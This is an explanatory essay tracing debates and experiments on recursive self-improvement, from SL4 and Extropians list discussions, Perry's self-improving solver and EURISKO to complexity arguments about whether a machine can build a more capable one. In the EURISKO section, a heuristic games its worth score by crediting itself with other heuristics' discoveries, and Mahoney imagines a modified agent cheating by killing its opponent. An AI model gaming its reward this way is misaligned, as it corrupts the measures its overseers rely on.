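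On 15 April, Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how hard an improvement is to find. Suppose a system has solution P to some problem and could move to another solution, Q. He defined the distance from P to Q as the computing power the system must spend to get there, or, more narrowly, as the inverse of the probability that it will take that step. If the system needs to go through Q to reach a still better solution, R, the total depends on whether it can recognise Q as progress:

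```
Q looks no better than P:    distance(P, R) = distance(P, Q) × distance(Q, R)
Q looks better than P:       distance(P, R) = distance(P, Q) + distance(Q, R)
```

If the steps from P to Q and from Q to R each take about 1,000 trials, a system that can't recognise Q as progress will need about a million trials to reach R, while one that can will need about 2,000. Yudkowsky called a problem "tractable" if the system has the resources to reach a solution, and "manageable" if it can get there by steps that each look like an improvement. He wrote that an AI begins to mature as a seed AI when adding useful complexity to itself becomes tractable, and achieves recursive self-improvement when this also becomes manageable. He also distinguished optimisations, which only take a system from P to Q faster, from changes that alter which solutions it explores.

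This answers Szegedy better than the three brains did. Two universal machines may both be able to reach R, but if one needs 500 times as many trials as the other, an experimenter can find that out by counting trials, without proving a lower bound. The distance still depends on the problem and on what the system already knows, so Szegedy was still right to demand a task. Yudkowsky supplied no measurements. Six years later, in *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) was still asking the list for a simulated environment in which agents improve themselves.

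Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about when an AI would be ready to work on its own source code. In an exchange on 23 June 2002, Yudkowsky expected its understanding of code to be well ahead of its understanding of human language, because an AI can experiment with code quickly and without knowing about the outside world. Goertzel considered intelligent self-rewriting harder than mastering human language, because programmers routinely handle logical constructions that are rare in ordinary English. He expected an AI to learn to program largely as people do, by reading other programmers' code and working with them. His plan to begin with schemas fits that view.

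### Where replication came up

Self-replication came up in these discussions mostly as a danger or a doubtful comparison. On the Extropians list in November 1999, Rob Harris likened seed AI to the evolution of life, and Yudkowsky disputed the analogy. In October 2000, Brian Atkins told the same list that the Singularity Institute then had no plans to use evolutionary programming, in which programmers breed new programs by copying and varying old ones. Leitl thought some such method might be unavoidable, and asked in February 2002 how an AI could enhance itself without it.

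On the same day, Yudkowsky guessed that 80 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 per cent into making that intelligence self-improving and 10 per cent into making it Friendly. His estimate doesn't include replication, but that is weak evidence that he considered it unnecessary. Copying software takes so little effort that he might have left it out even if he thought every seed AI would have to do it.

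In May 2002, a worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, got into the file-sharing network Kazaa. A discussion on the Extropians list moved on to whether a transhuman AI could spread across the internet. Samantha Atkins thought it "a pretty far jump" from a simple worm, which could spread but lacked intelligence, to such an AI. She questioned whether anyone had the skill to write one and whether it could travel that way at all.

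The most direct argument about reproduction on SL4 took place in January 2004, under the heading "Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence". Yudkowsky held that natural selection needs many conditions, including frequent deaths to free up resources, substantial heritable variation and many generations. Perry Metzger thought it needs much less. He pointed out that many single-celled species evolve despite having no appreciable limit on their lifespans, and that even slight advantages build up like compound interest. He expected competition for limited resources to keep shaping intelligent beings as it had in the past.

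Metzger's argument was about what would happen once superintelligent beings existed, so even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that an AI must reproduce to become superintelligent. He also expected future beings to make their descendants by "design rather than blind mutation of a blueprint", which would make those descendants successors rather than copies.

In October 2004, Michael Wilson brought up replicators in a discussion of Nick Bostrom's essay on the future of human evolution. Wilson feared that if people modified themselves into efficient minds with no inner experience, competition would eventually fill the universe with "selfish replicators". He saw replication as a danger that could follow self-modification, not as a means of achieving it. He did consider complete introspection essential, meaning a mind's ability to see all of its own workings, and estimated that it was "about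 a third of the basis for seed AI". A program with complete access to its own code would have the self-description it needs to copy itself, but Wilson was interested in using that access to reason better.

None of these posters called self-replication a prerequisite for self-improvement. Leitl came closest, but his question about evolutionary methods was about a way of finding improvements.

### Yampolskiy's three classes

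The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015), later sorted self-changing programs into three classes. His "self-modification" covers changes that produce no improvement, as when a virus changes how its code looks to escape detection without changing what it does. "Self-improvement", the weak kind, covers programs that tune or customise themselves without becoming fundamentally more capable. "Recursive self-improvement", the strong kind, covers programs that can repeatedly replace their original algorithm with a completely different one, with each version better than the original at optimising later versions. Yampolskiy acknowledged that each class contains the next, but he treated them as separate for convenience.

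A program can improve its own code and still belong to the weak class. Yampolskiy's example is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own source code. It might become 20 per cent faster the first time, 3 per cent faster the second, and no faster after a few more rounds. Adding hardware doesn't automatically count as recursive either. Buying more memory only makes a system bigger, though engineering a faster type of memory may make it better at improving itself.

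Most of the examples from SL4 and the Extropians list fit into these classes, some of them only on a condition:

| Example | Yampolskiy's class | Copies itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A worm that disguises its code | Modification | Yes |
| Goertzel's human brain, learning | Weak improvement | No |
| Novamente, if a fixed learner rewrites its schemas | Weak improvement | Not necessarily |
| Novamente, if its schemas also improve how it learns | Recursive, if the learning methods keep changing fundamentally | Not necessarily |
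| Yudkowsky's drop into machine code, if it only adds speed | Weak improvement | Not necessarily |
| An AI that repeatedly redesigns its own reasoning | Recursive | Not necessarily |
| Metzger's designed descendants | Recursive, if each generation is better at designing the next | No, it builds successors |

Goertzel's human brain is the most debatable entry. Yampolskiy put learning to learn in the weak class, which agrees with Yudkowsky's 2002 reading. Yet the student who found a better way to study became better at improving. Her case counts as weak only because Yampolskiy also requires a completely different algorithm, and he gave no test for when an algorithm is different enough. Szegedy could have raised his objection again here.

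Yampolskiy also had trouble drawing the boundary. He wrote in 2015 that no working RSI software was known to exist, but in the same paper he credited Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first concrete RSI algorithms, one of which could already solve complex tasks. He also said that human scientists who use better and better software to build AI are engaged in a limited form of "indirect" recursive improvement, but that this is not really self-improvement while the scientists themselves stay the same. Usage has since become looser. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors", which allows people to do much of the work.

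Yampolskiy listed instant duplication, along with longer working hours and faster communication, among the advantages over human programmers that would help an AI succeed at RSI. To improve, he wrote, a scientifically competent system might "engineer and test its own replacement". Testing a replacement before switching to it requires both versions to exist for a while, but the second need not be a copy of the first.

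## Programs that improved their own copies and then stalled

For his doctorate in computer science at the University of Colorado, R. Michael Perry had built a program by 1984 that engineered and tested its own replacement. He had the idea of recursive self-improvement in high school, in about 1965, and expected the gains to snowball. Perry later worked for the cryonics organisation Alcor and described his experiment in its magazine, *Cryonics* (1999). The programmer Hal Finney summarised the article for the Extropians list that September, in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI* (Finney, 1999), and tried to explain why the gains had stalled.

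### The doctor and the patient

In Finney's description, Perry began with two identical instances of one program. Finney called them the doctor and the patient, which were not Perry's terms. They went through a cycle:

1. The doctor alters the patient's heuristics, the rules of thumb it uses to attack problems.
2. The patient works on test problems for a fixed time, and its score counts as its "IQ".
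3. The doctor uses the score to decide what to alter next.
4. After some time, a copy of the improved patient overwrites the doctor, and the cycle starts again.

Perry hoped that whatever made the patient better at the test problems would also make it a better doctor.

The program could work on itself because Perry gave every problem the same form. Each had a starting object, or "seed", a program for generating new objects from it, a program for turning those objects into finished candidates, and a program for scoring each candidate from 0 to 1. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, a candidate is a list of cities, and shorter routes score higher. When the problem was to find a better problem solver, the candidates were Lisp programs and the seed was usually the current solver. Each candidate's score was its average performance on a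 computer-generated set of problems. The generating program offered menus of alternatives, so a solver that chose better from them could get better results.

The main run took about 90 minutes on a VAX-11/780, a late-1970s computer. The solver produced a version of itself with a different mix of heuristics and a higher IQ score. Perry then set the new solver to work on itself. After two or three rounds, the solver couldn't improve itself any further in the time he allowed, and it was still "very far from spectacular".

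Some of the improvement was real. Perry compared an original and an improved solver on a travelling salesman problem that he had kept out of the IQ test, and the improved one usually found a shorter route in the same number of steps. But steps did not always take the same amount of machine time, and by that measure the improved solver was clearly better only when both started from a naive method.

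The copying worked throughout. Neither Perry nor Finney mentions a faulty copy, and the last solver was as easy to duplicate as the first. The search for improvements failed, and more copies of the last solver would not have helped, since they would all have had the same heuristics. A second instance was useful mainly because the doctor stayed intact while the patient was being changed in ways that might have ruined it. Perry also says he started each new round himself, so the experiment doesn't show a program that replicated without help.

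Perry later found a flaw in the snowball argument. Suppose 24 hours of self-improvement would make a solver called Pete as good as another called Joe. If both face a problem that takes a month, Pete can spend the first day improving itself and finish only about a day after Joe. Perry concluded that the "spiral of acceleration" Marvin Minsky had predicted in 1968 has some built-in limits. That is true of Joe's lead over Pete, which can also improve itself, but Joe's lead over a solver that can't could still be enormous.

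### Finney's two explanations

Finney's first explanation was that the program had reached a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, although a very different one might be much better. The sorting program in the first section gets stuck in the same way at blocks of 128 items. Finney thought people could easily see when a less intelligent program was stuck like this. He doubted that they could see it at their own level of intelligence, and wrote that humans may be "just as limited as Mike's little Lisp programs".

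Perry's result is weaker evidence for a trap than this suggests, because his last solver may have been slow rather than stuck. It failed to improve within the time he allowed, but in his theory, a solver with unlimited time for searching and testing would approach the best solver in the space he had defined.

The second explanation was that each improvement made the program harder to improve. Finney borrowed the idea of gain from physics, where it means the size of a system's output change relative to its input change, and proposed an "intelligence gain":

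```
gain = how much smarter / how much more complicated

50% smarter for 25% more complexity:   50 / 25 = 2
X% smarter for 2X% more complexity:    X / 2X  = 0.5
```

Finney argued that a program needs a gain above 1 to improve itself exponentially, because otherwise the problem gets harder faster than the program gets smarter. With a gain of 2, five rounds that each add 50 per cent to a program's intelligence and 25 per cent to its complexity would make it about 7.6 times as smart and 3.1 times as complicated. With a gain of 0.5, five rounds that each add 10 per cent to its intelligence and 20 per cent to its complexity would make it 1.6 times as smart and 2.5 times as complicated. He saw no reason for the gain to stay constant, so a program might do well for a long time and then reach a level where it improved very slowly.

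The ratio has no definite value because Finney didn't specify how to measure the two quantities. Perry's IQ score stops working as solvers improve, because it never exceeds 1 and a solver that scores 0.8 can't become 50 per cent better. The gain also depends on how we measure complexity. If we count a program's parts, 25 per cent more parts is 25 per cent more complexity, and the gain in Finney's first example is 2, which passes the test. If we count the pairs of parts that might interfere with one another, 25 per cent more parts means about 56 per cent more pairs, and the gain falls to 0.9, which fails it.

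The ratio is also misleading when an improvement makes a program simpler. Deleting a useless heuristic might make a solver 5 per cent smarter and 5 per cent less complicated, which gives a gain of −1. That is far below Finney's threshold, even though making a solver both smarter and simpler is the best kind of change. Finney gave no complexity figures for Perry's solvers, so we can't tell whether low gain caused the stall. The improved solver did less well when measured by machine time, which would fit his explanation if its heuristics took longer to run.

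### Yudkowsky's reply and the self-optimising compiler

Yudkowsky replied the same day that these hypotheses were far too general to explain the failure of what was probably a simple program. He nicknamed the program "Docpat". In his view, a limited set of heuristics can make only a limited set of improvements. After that, the new heuristics may work faster, but they can't improve in new ways.

Yudkowsky blamed three things in particular. Docpat lacked scalability, because extra speed would only have given it the same results sooner, whereas extra speed had changed how well the chess computer Deep Blue played. It suffered from circularity, because the optimising program was too similar to the program it optimised, and both were too simple. Its heuristics also lacked generality. Yudkowsky's own design, Elisson, was meant to reduce the circularity by having the whole intelligence optimise a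 single module that worked quite differently from the whole.

Yudkowsky's point about circularity matters because Perry's doctor and patient started as exact copies. If he was right, their similarity was a handicap, and a copy is the wrong kind of partner for a self-improving program. He offered no experiment to support this. His point about speed is also doubtful, because he relied on Finney's summary and because Perry's theory implied that more time would produce better solvers. Perry hoped to test this on his desktop PC, which he reckoned was 10,000 times as powerful as the VAX.

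Yudkowsky added that there is a long way to go from a "self-optimizing compiler" to a seed AI. A compiler translates a program from the language its programmers use into machine code. An optimising compiler also makes the program faster, without changing what it does. If programmers write such a compiler in its own language, it can compile itself, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion Magic*, worked out what would happen. Let S be the compiler's source code, and C0 a slow working version of it:

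```
C0 compiles S  →  C1   (runs faster, finds the same optimisations)
C1 compiles S  →  C1   (the same output again)
```

C1 finds the same optimisations as C0, because C0 was not allowed to change what the program does. Given the same source code, C1 produces the same machine code in less time. A second pass therefore brings no further improvement and outputs an exact copy of C1, which is the first time the compiler reproduces itself.

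Yudkowsky noted one exception. Suppose the compiler has too many possible optimisations to try and stops when its time runs out. A faster version would then get through more of them. If the first pass makes it 20 per cent faster, and the benefit is proportional to the compiler's speed, the passes go like this:

```
speed after first pass:    1 + 0.2 × 1     = 1.2
speed after second pass:   1 + 0.2 × 1.2   = 1.24
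speed after third pass:    1 + 0.2 × 1.24  = 1.248
limit:                     1 / (1 − 0.2)   = 1.25
```

Each gain is a fifth of the one before. After two passes the compiler has 24 of the 25 percentage points it will ever gain, so anyone timing it would see progress almost stop after two or three rounds, much as Perry did. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another essay, likens the ordinary self-optimising compiler to buying a single bond. An investor who buys $100,000 of bonds at 5 per cent and never reinvests the interest receives the same $5,000 every year, while one who reinvests four-fifths of it will have about $219,000 after 20 years.

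### EURISKO

Yudkowsky had compared Docpat with EURISKO, a more sophisticated program by the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat. EURISKO grew out of Lenat's 1976 program AM, which started from set theory and rediscovered arithmetic. AM worked by altering short pieces of Lisp. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets produces a broader concept that also makes sense. But as AM's definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, fewer of the alterations were useful. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown considered AM's ultimate limitation to be its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had appeared.

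EURISKO was designed to remove that limitation. It stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so heuristics could alter other heuristics, including the ones that did the altering (Lenat, 1983, *EURISKO*). Each concept had a record with labelled slots, including one that rated the concept's worth from 0 to 1,000. The program chose a promising task from a list, applied the relevant heuristics, and analysed how well they had worked.

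In one case EURISKO generalised a successful heuristic, H12, by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version seemed relevant far more often but was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, and kept the one that forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

At first such alterations nearly always produced rubbish, because each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code. Over six years Lenat split the blocks into more and more specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three. Small alterations then began to produce sensible results again. EURISKO itself generated some of the new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

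EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. It simulated battles for 1,300 hours of computer time. Its final fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, while most opponents brought about 20 large ones. It also found loopholes in the rules. A hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

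Lenat told the journalist George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand. He credited about 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO. The program produced all the innovative designs, but Lenat went through its results after every 12 hours or so of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. EURISKO also designed a simple component for three-dimensional computer chips that performs two logical operations at once.

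EURISKO did less well at improving its own workings. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it produced 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat let the program modify its control code so that it could improve it, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". One heuristic, H59, earned almost the highest possible worth by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Lenat had to block EURISKO from modifying some of the code to stop this kind of cheating.

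EURISKO repeatedly made altered copies of individual heuristics, but Lenat describes no stage at which it had to copy all of itself. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, though recent coding agents have since surpassed it. He wrote in *Recursion Magic* that its improvements had not led to enough further improvements, because it made changes blindly or by simple rules and lacked "insight", the abstract knowledge that shortens a search.

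Lenat put more weight on representation, meaning whether a program stores its knowledge in a form that small changes can improve. He later built Cyc, a large store of everyday knowledge. According to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, he originally intended Cyc as a knowledge assistant for EURISKO. Whichever of them was right, EURISKO was short of good changes to try, and extra copies would not have supplied them.

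### Is unlimited self-improvement a fallacy?

After decades of such stalls, many AI researchers came to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examined the arguments on both sides and asked whether a learning program can reach a level of ability, which he called universality, at which it can keep improving itself forever.

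One argument against universality is that every known animal, including humans, stops at some limit. Another is that past AI programs have stopped at one too, and AM and EURISKO are the usual examples because they came closest to success. A third is that a learner must favour some kinds of answer over others, and the more strongly it does so, the faster it learns but the narrower its range. Any learner fast enough to be useful would then be too narrow to be universal.

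One of Hall's arguments in favour is that living cells reproduce themselves, although no manufacturing system that engineers had built could do so. Hall suggested that the mind might contain a "concept constructor" comparable to von Neumann's universal constructor. The analogy shows that a record of failure doesn't prove impossibility. But it leaves out the step of finding a description of a better machine, which is where Perry's program failed. Von Neumann's constructor is given the descriptions it builds from.

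Hall found the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but a community can try many assumptions until some fit. Science has no obvious upper limit, and if engineers can build one AI of human ability, they can also build a machine that emulates a whole community. Copying that AI would be an easy way to produce the community's members. But identical copies would share the same assumptions, so they would have to diverge before they could search as a community does.

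Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but he expected it to require a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He also expected any takeoff to be slower than some people feared. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", which looks badly wrong now that coding agents exist.

### A neural network that outputs its own weights

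The computer copied all of these programs, so none of them had to use its own ability to do it. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a neural network to produce its own weights. A network normally has far more weights than outputs, so it can't produce them all at once. Theirs received the position of one weight at a time and output an estimate of its value. Some connections at the input were random and fixed, and the network didn't have to reproduce those.

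The copying error was the sum of the squared differences between the network's estimates of its weights and the actual weights, so a perfect copy would score zero. Ordinary training reduced the error from 90.16 to 32.10. Alternating training with "regeneration", which replaced the network's weights with its own estimates of them, brought it down to 0.86. Regeneration without training soon drove every weight to zero. A network of zeros outputs only zeros, so it copies itself perfectly but can do nothing else.

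Chang and Lipson then trained a network of 21,100 weights to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits. It identified 90.41 per cent of 10,000 test images correctly, compared with 96.33 per cent for an identical network trained only on digits.

After the first few rounds of training, the network kept getting better at recognising digits but worse at copying itself. Both tasks used the same weights, so every change that helped with digits also changed what the network had to copy. This was one small network with one easy task, and the conflict might be weaker in a larger network with spare capacity. Chang and Lipson still hoped that self-replication would lead to continual improvement through natural selection.

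*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) disputes that such networks really replicate themselves, because they depend on outside machinery for both copying and training. It adds that a network trained only to output its own weights can't evolve on its own. The network lost accuracy because it had to do part of the copying. An ordinary file-copying command would have duplicated all 21,100 weights exactly, without reducing the network's accuracy.

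## Can a machine build a machine more complex than itself?

Perry's solver and EURISKO stalled because they ran out of good changes to try. Such stalls might have a more general cause. If no machine can build one more complex than itself, then perhaps every series of self-improving programs must eventually stop improving, however well each program searches. Von Neumann discussed this problem in the 1949 lectures where he described his self-reproducing automaton.

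### Von Neumann's threshold

Von Neumann observed that opposite answers both seem obvious. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. If automaton A builds automaton B, A must contain a complete description of B and rules for building it, so A ought to be more complicated than B. Complexity would then fall with every generation, a tendency he called "degenerative". But today's organisms descend from far simpler ones, and he found it inconceivable that those ancestors had contained any description of their descendants.

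He reconciled the two by proposing a minimum number of parts, below which an automaton can build only simpler automata. Above that minimum, it can build others as complex as itself or more so, and the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". For machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions, but admitted he had no good estimate.

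Von Neumann called complexity "complication" and defined it as "the potentiality to do things". By this definition, an object that can do difficult things is highly complicated, however simple its construction. Yet he stated the threshold as a number of parts, which measures construction, and he called this the crudest possible standard. He conceded that nobody yet knew what complication was or how to measure it. He pointed out that physicists had studied simple machines for a long time before they arrived at the right concepts of energy and entropy.

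The choice of measure matters even for his own automaton. Suppose its constructor, copier and controller, A + B + C, receive a description that also includes some further device, D:

```
A + B + C, with I(A + B + C + D)
    builds
A + B + C + D, with I(A + B + C + D)
```

The offspring has every part its parent has, plus D, so by a count of parts it is more complex. But the parent already carried a full description of D, so no new design has appeared. The next generation is identical to the offspring, so complexity increases only once.

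Von Neumann left open whether automata could keep building more complicated types, partly because he thought the question needed a clearer definition of "efficiency". He suggested that an automaton might contain devices that rewrite its description in response to outside stimuli, so its offspring would inherit the effects of its experience. He also thought conflicts between automata might lead to natural selection.

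*The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the idea exact by assigning each machine a "generation rank". The paper proves that in most cases the rank falls irreversibly from parent to offspring, and that there is a threshold. But the theory is about whether offspring can reproduce as well as their parents, which is a much weaker requirement than being better than them.

### Mahoney's challenge

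On 15 June 2008, Mahoney asked on SL4 whether anyone had a model of RSI, meaning a simulated environment in which agents make themselves more intelligent, or better by some other suitable measure. He excluded genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an outside fitness function selects among them. He also excluded agents that receive outside information about how to improve, because "They have to figure it out for themselves." The agents could be much less intelligent than people. He asked why anyone should believe that humans were close to RSI if nobody could build even this.

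Mahoney gave arguments on both sides. In favour, he noted that about 10 million bits of genetic information produce a brain that can learn a billion bits, and concluded that our own code is not too big for us to understand. Against RSI, he offered four points:

- A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity.
- An agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that smart.
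- Nobody knows how to test for IQs above 200.
- He knew of no models of RSI except evolutionary ones.

The claim about Turing machines would prove von Neumann's worry correct. The algorithmic complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. If machine P outputs machine Q, then the shortest program that produces P can also be used to produce Q, by running P and keeping its output. It seems to follow that Q can't be more complex than P.

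### De Blanc's counting machine

A week later, Mark Nuzzolilo started a reply from Mahoney's claim, and Peter de Blanc answered with a proof that it is false:

1. Machine 1 builds a copy of itself, but adds one to a model number in the copy's memory. The copy is machine 2, which builds machine 3 in the same way, and so on for ever.
2. No two of these machines are the same, because their model numbers differ. The line therefore contains infinitely many different machines.
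3. Let K be the complexity of machine 1. Any machine of complexity K or less has a program of at most K bits, and there are fewer than 2ᴷ⁺¹ such programs. So only finitely many machines have complexity K or less.
4. Infinitely many machines can't all belong to a finite set, so some machine in the line has complexity greater than K. Let machine N be the first one that does.
5. Machine N − 1 then has complexity K or less, and it builds machine N, which has complexity greater than K.

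So machine N − 1 builds a machine more complex than itself. Mahoney's claim fails because it leaves out the few bits needed for the instruction to run P and keep the result.

The proof doesn't get a self-improver very far, though. Those few bits don't add up from one generation to the next, because "do this a million times" is much shorter than a million separate instructions. To specify the n-th machine, we need only the program for machine 1, the number n, and a fixed instruction for combining them. Writing n in binary takes about log₂(n) bits, so apart from a few bits to mark where the number ends:

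```
complexity of machine n  ≤  complexity of machine 1 + log₂(n) + a constant
```

After a million generations the line has gained about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary text, and after a billion it has gained about 30. The gain isn't steady, since a machine whose model number is a one followed by a hundred zeros is simpler to describe than most of its ancestors.

The same limit applies to every line of machines that starts from a fixed program and receives no outside input, however clever the machines are, because we can always specify the n-th machine as "start with the first and take n − 1 steps". De Blanc's machine gains complexity about as fast as any such line can, even though it does nothing useful with its number.

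Lines that do receive something from outside can gain complexity much faster. *Emergence of complex data from simple local rules in a network game* (2020) describes models from "metabiology", a mathematical theory of evolving programs, in which one organism at a time mutates. In these models, a line reaches N bits of complexity after about N²(log N)² mutations. For 1,000 bits that is roughly 100 million mutations, give or take a constant factor, while the counting machine would need about 10³⁰¹ generations. Each mutation comes from outside the organism, so it can bring in information the organism lacked.

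*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) studies computable systems that keep adapting to a changing environment. It proves that if the complexity of their adapted states grows without limit, in a sense the paper defines, then no algorithm can decide more than a finite number of the times at which they are adapted.

### Complexity and capability

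Thomas McCabe replied to de Blanc on 24 June that the proof was correct but "this isn't really the point". He cited the general theorem:

```
complexity of output  ≤  complexity of program + complexity of input + a constant
```

McCabe thought this mattered little to AI, because any real device receives enormously complex input and the theorem hardly restricts such a device. A compressed one-megabyte photograph can supply up to 8 million bits, far more than the counting machine could gain in any realistic number of generations. The brain also relies on input. By Mahoney's own figures, the genes hold 10 million bits and the brain learns a billion, so nearly all of what it learns must come from the world.

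McCabe's other reason was that complexity isn't what we care about. A billion PCs can do vastly more work than one, but their complexity is probably within a few orders of magnitude of a single PC's. If the PCs are identical, a description of one plus the instruction "make a billion" describes them all, and the instruction adds only about 30 bits. Copying can therefore increase how much work a system can do while adding almost nothing to its complexity.

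Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, still assumed that a more capable system must be more complex. He described the fundamental open problem of RSI as whether a system can intentionally invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". But a system can become more capable without becoming more complex. The sorting program in the first section, for example, became faster by changing its block size from 64 to 128.

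A Twitter user named Anton later revived the complexity argument. In response, the LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self-improvement* points out that a bad reasoner can be extremely complex, because a description of it must include exactly how it goes wrong. (Kolmogorov complexity is another name for algorithmic complexity.) One reader gave the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program might store a hundred measured positions and draw straight lines between them. A simpler program might compute a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity, and it would predict the path better.

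The argument does apply in one special case, when an AI is already the shortest possible program that predicts as well as it does. Any better predictor must be at least as long, and if it is longer by more than a constant, the AI can't produce it without outside information. But programmers are very unlikely to write the shortest possible program by accident, and, as explained in the second section, no general method can find the shortest version of every program.

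Algorithmic complexity also ignores running time. Another reader compared two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself, after one had played a single game and the other 10²⁰ games. Their source code differs only in the few characters that set the number of games, so they have almost the same complexity. But the second plays much better, and the first would need far more running time to match it.

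If capability is what matters, a theory of self-improvement should describe how capability grows. In February 2009, Hines (2009), in *simplistic models of capability growth*, offered SL4 several equations for this. One has a threshold like von Neumann's, and Hines thought it was the model that most talk about general AI relied on:

```
growth in capability  =  engineers' contribution
                         + (rate × capability, but only above the threshold)
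```

Suppose engineers add 1 unit of capability a year, starting from zero. Once the system reaches 10 units, it also improves itself continuously, at a yearly rate of half its current capability. It takes ten years to reach 10 units, and after another ten it has about 1,780.

Other assumptions give very different results. In another of Hines's models, the rate of growth is inversely proportional to capability, so each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. In a third, all work passes through a part that the system can modify and a part that it can't. If the fixed part has a speed of 10, raising the modifiable part's speed from 10 to 90 raises the overall speed from 5 to 9, and no further improvement to the modifiable part can bring the overall speed to 10. None of these equations includes complexity or copying. Hines offered them to make disagreements precise and gave no data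 to choose between them.

### Testing a smarter agent

Mahoney claims that an agent able to test for a smarter agent would already be that smart. This would be a problem even if complexity weren't, because a program has to recognise improvements in order to keep them.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. To find the prime factors of 8,051, we could divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on until we reach the 23rd prime, 83, which divides it evenly. To check the answer, we need only multiply 83 by 97. With larger numbers the difference becomes enormous.

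Mahoney raised such tests himself on 20 June 2008. He had already explained that "figuring out for themselves" meant that the parent has sole authority to judge its children's fitness. His examples included factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes, proving theorems that a machine can check, and finding a smaller program that outputs a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. He also imagined an agent that makes a randomly modified copy of itself and plays chess against it, with the loser agreeing to die. He objected that a modified child might cheat, for instance by killing its opponent after losing its queen, and that the agents could improve no further if they ever solved chess.

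Factoring ever larger numbers would avoid the second flaw, but Mahoney objected that nobody had proved factoring is hard, and that people believed it was only because many had tried and failed. In his view, solving such a problem shows only that an agent is slightly more intelligent than the group that failed. But evidence of a slight improvement is most of what a self-improving program needs. If a parent can't factor a number in an hour and its successor can, the successor is better at that task, whether or not the problem is hard for everyone else. The successor can then test its own successors on larger numbers.

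The argument resumed in October 2009, when a poster named Luke proposed asking an AI to find the private key that matches a public key in RSA, an encryption system that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Mahoney asked how the tester should judge an AI that said this would take 10¹⁰⁰ years because no faster method exists. The tester couldn't tell whether that was true, but could easily check a key by using it to decrypt a message. A parent that accepts only successors with correct answers may reject some good ones, but it won't accept a wrong key.

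In Mahoney's most interesting design, a parent and a modified child set each other problems that are easy to check but may be hard to solve, until one of them loses. He thought it would fail because random changes usually make the child worse, and the contest picks the wrong winner too often to make up for that. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 1 child in 100 is better than its parent, the rest are worse, and the weaker player wins 10 per cent of the time. Out of 100 contests, about 10 worse children will replace their parents, compared with about one better child. But if each contest is the best of nine independent rounds, better replacements will outnumber worse ones by about 11 to 1. The extra rounds take time, but they allow a parent to select a child smarter than itself.

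Tests with checkable results still cover only some abilities. Yampolskiy asks how to compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and argues that every change improves performance in some areas and worsens it in others. A successor that factors larger numbers might plan badly. Testing a general intelligence is therefore a serious practical difficulty, though not the logical barrier that Mahoney described.

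Yampolskiy also tries to turn Mahoney's claim into a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, but then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of its solution, so it could solve the problem all along. This argument works only if "can't solve" means that the program can't solve the problem in any amount of time or by any means, including building something that can. With a time limit there is no contradiction, because a program that can't solve a problem in an hour might spend a day building a successor that can solve it in an hour.

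### Improvement without outside information

On 14 September 2008, Mahoney announced that he had written a "rather trivial" recursively self-improving program, along with a draft paper that defined RSI. In Yampolskiy's account of the definition, a program P receives a time limit t and outputs a number P(t), which counts as 0 if P hasn't finished after t steps. A goal G gives each output a score. P has the goal G if more time never lowers its score and eventually raises it. Another program, Q, improves on P if both have the goal and Q scores higher for some time limit, subject to a further condition about later times. The input −1 asks a program for its next version, and P₁ is an RSI program if:

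```
Pᵢ(−1) = Pᵢ₊₁ for every i, and each Pᵢ₊₁ improves on Pᵢ
```

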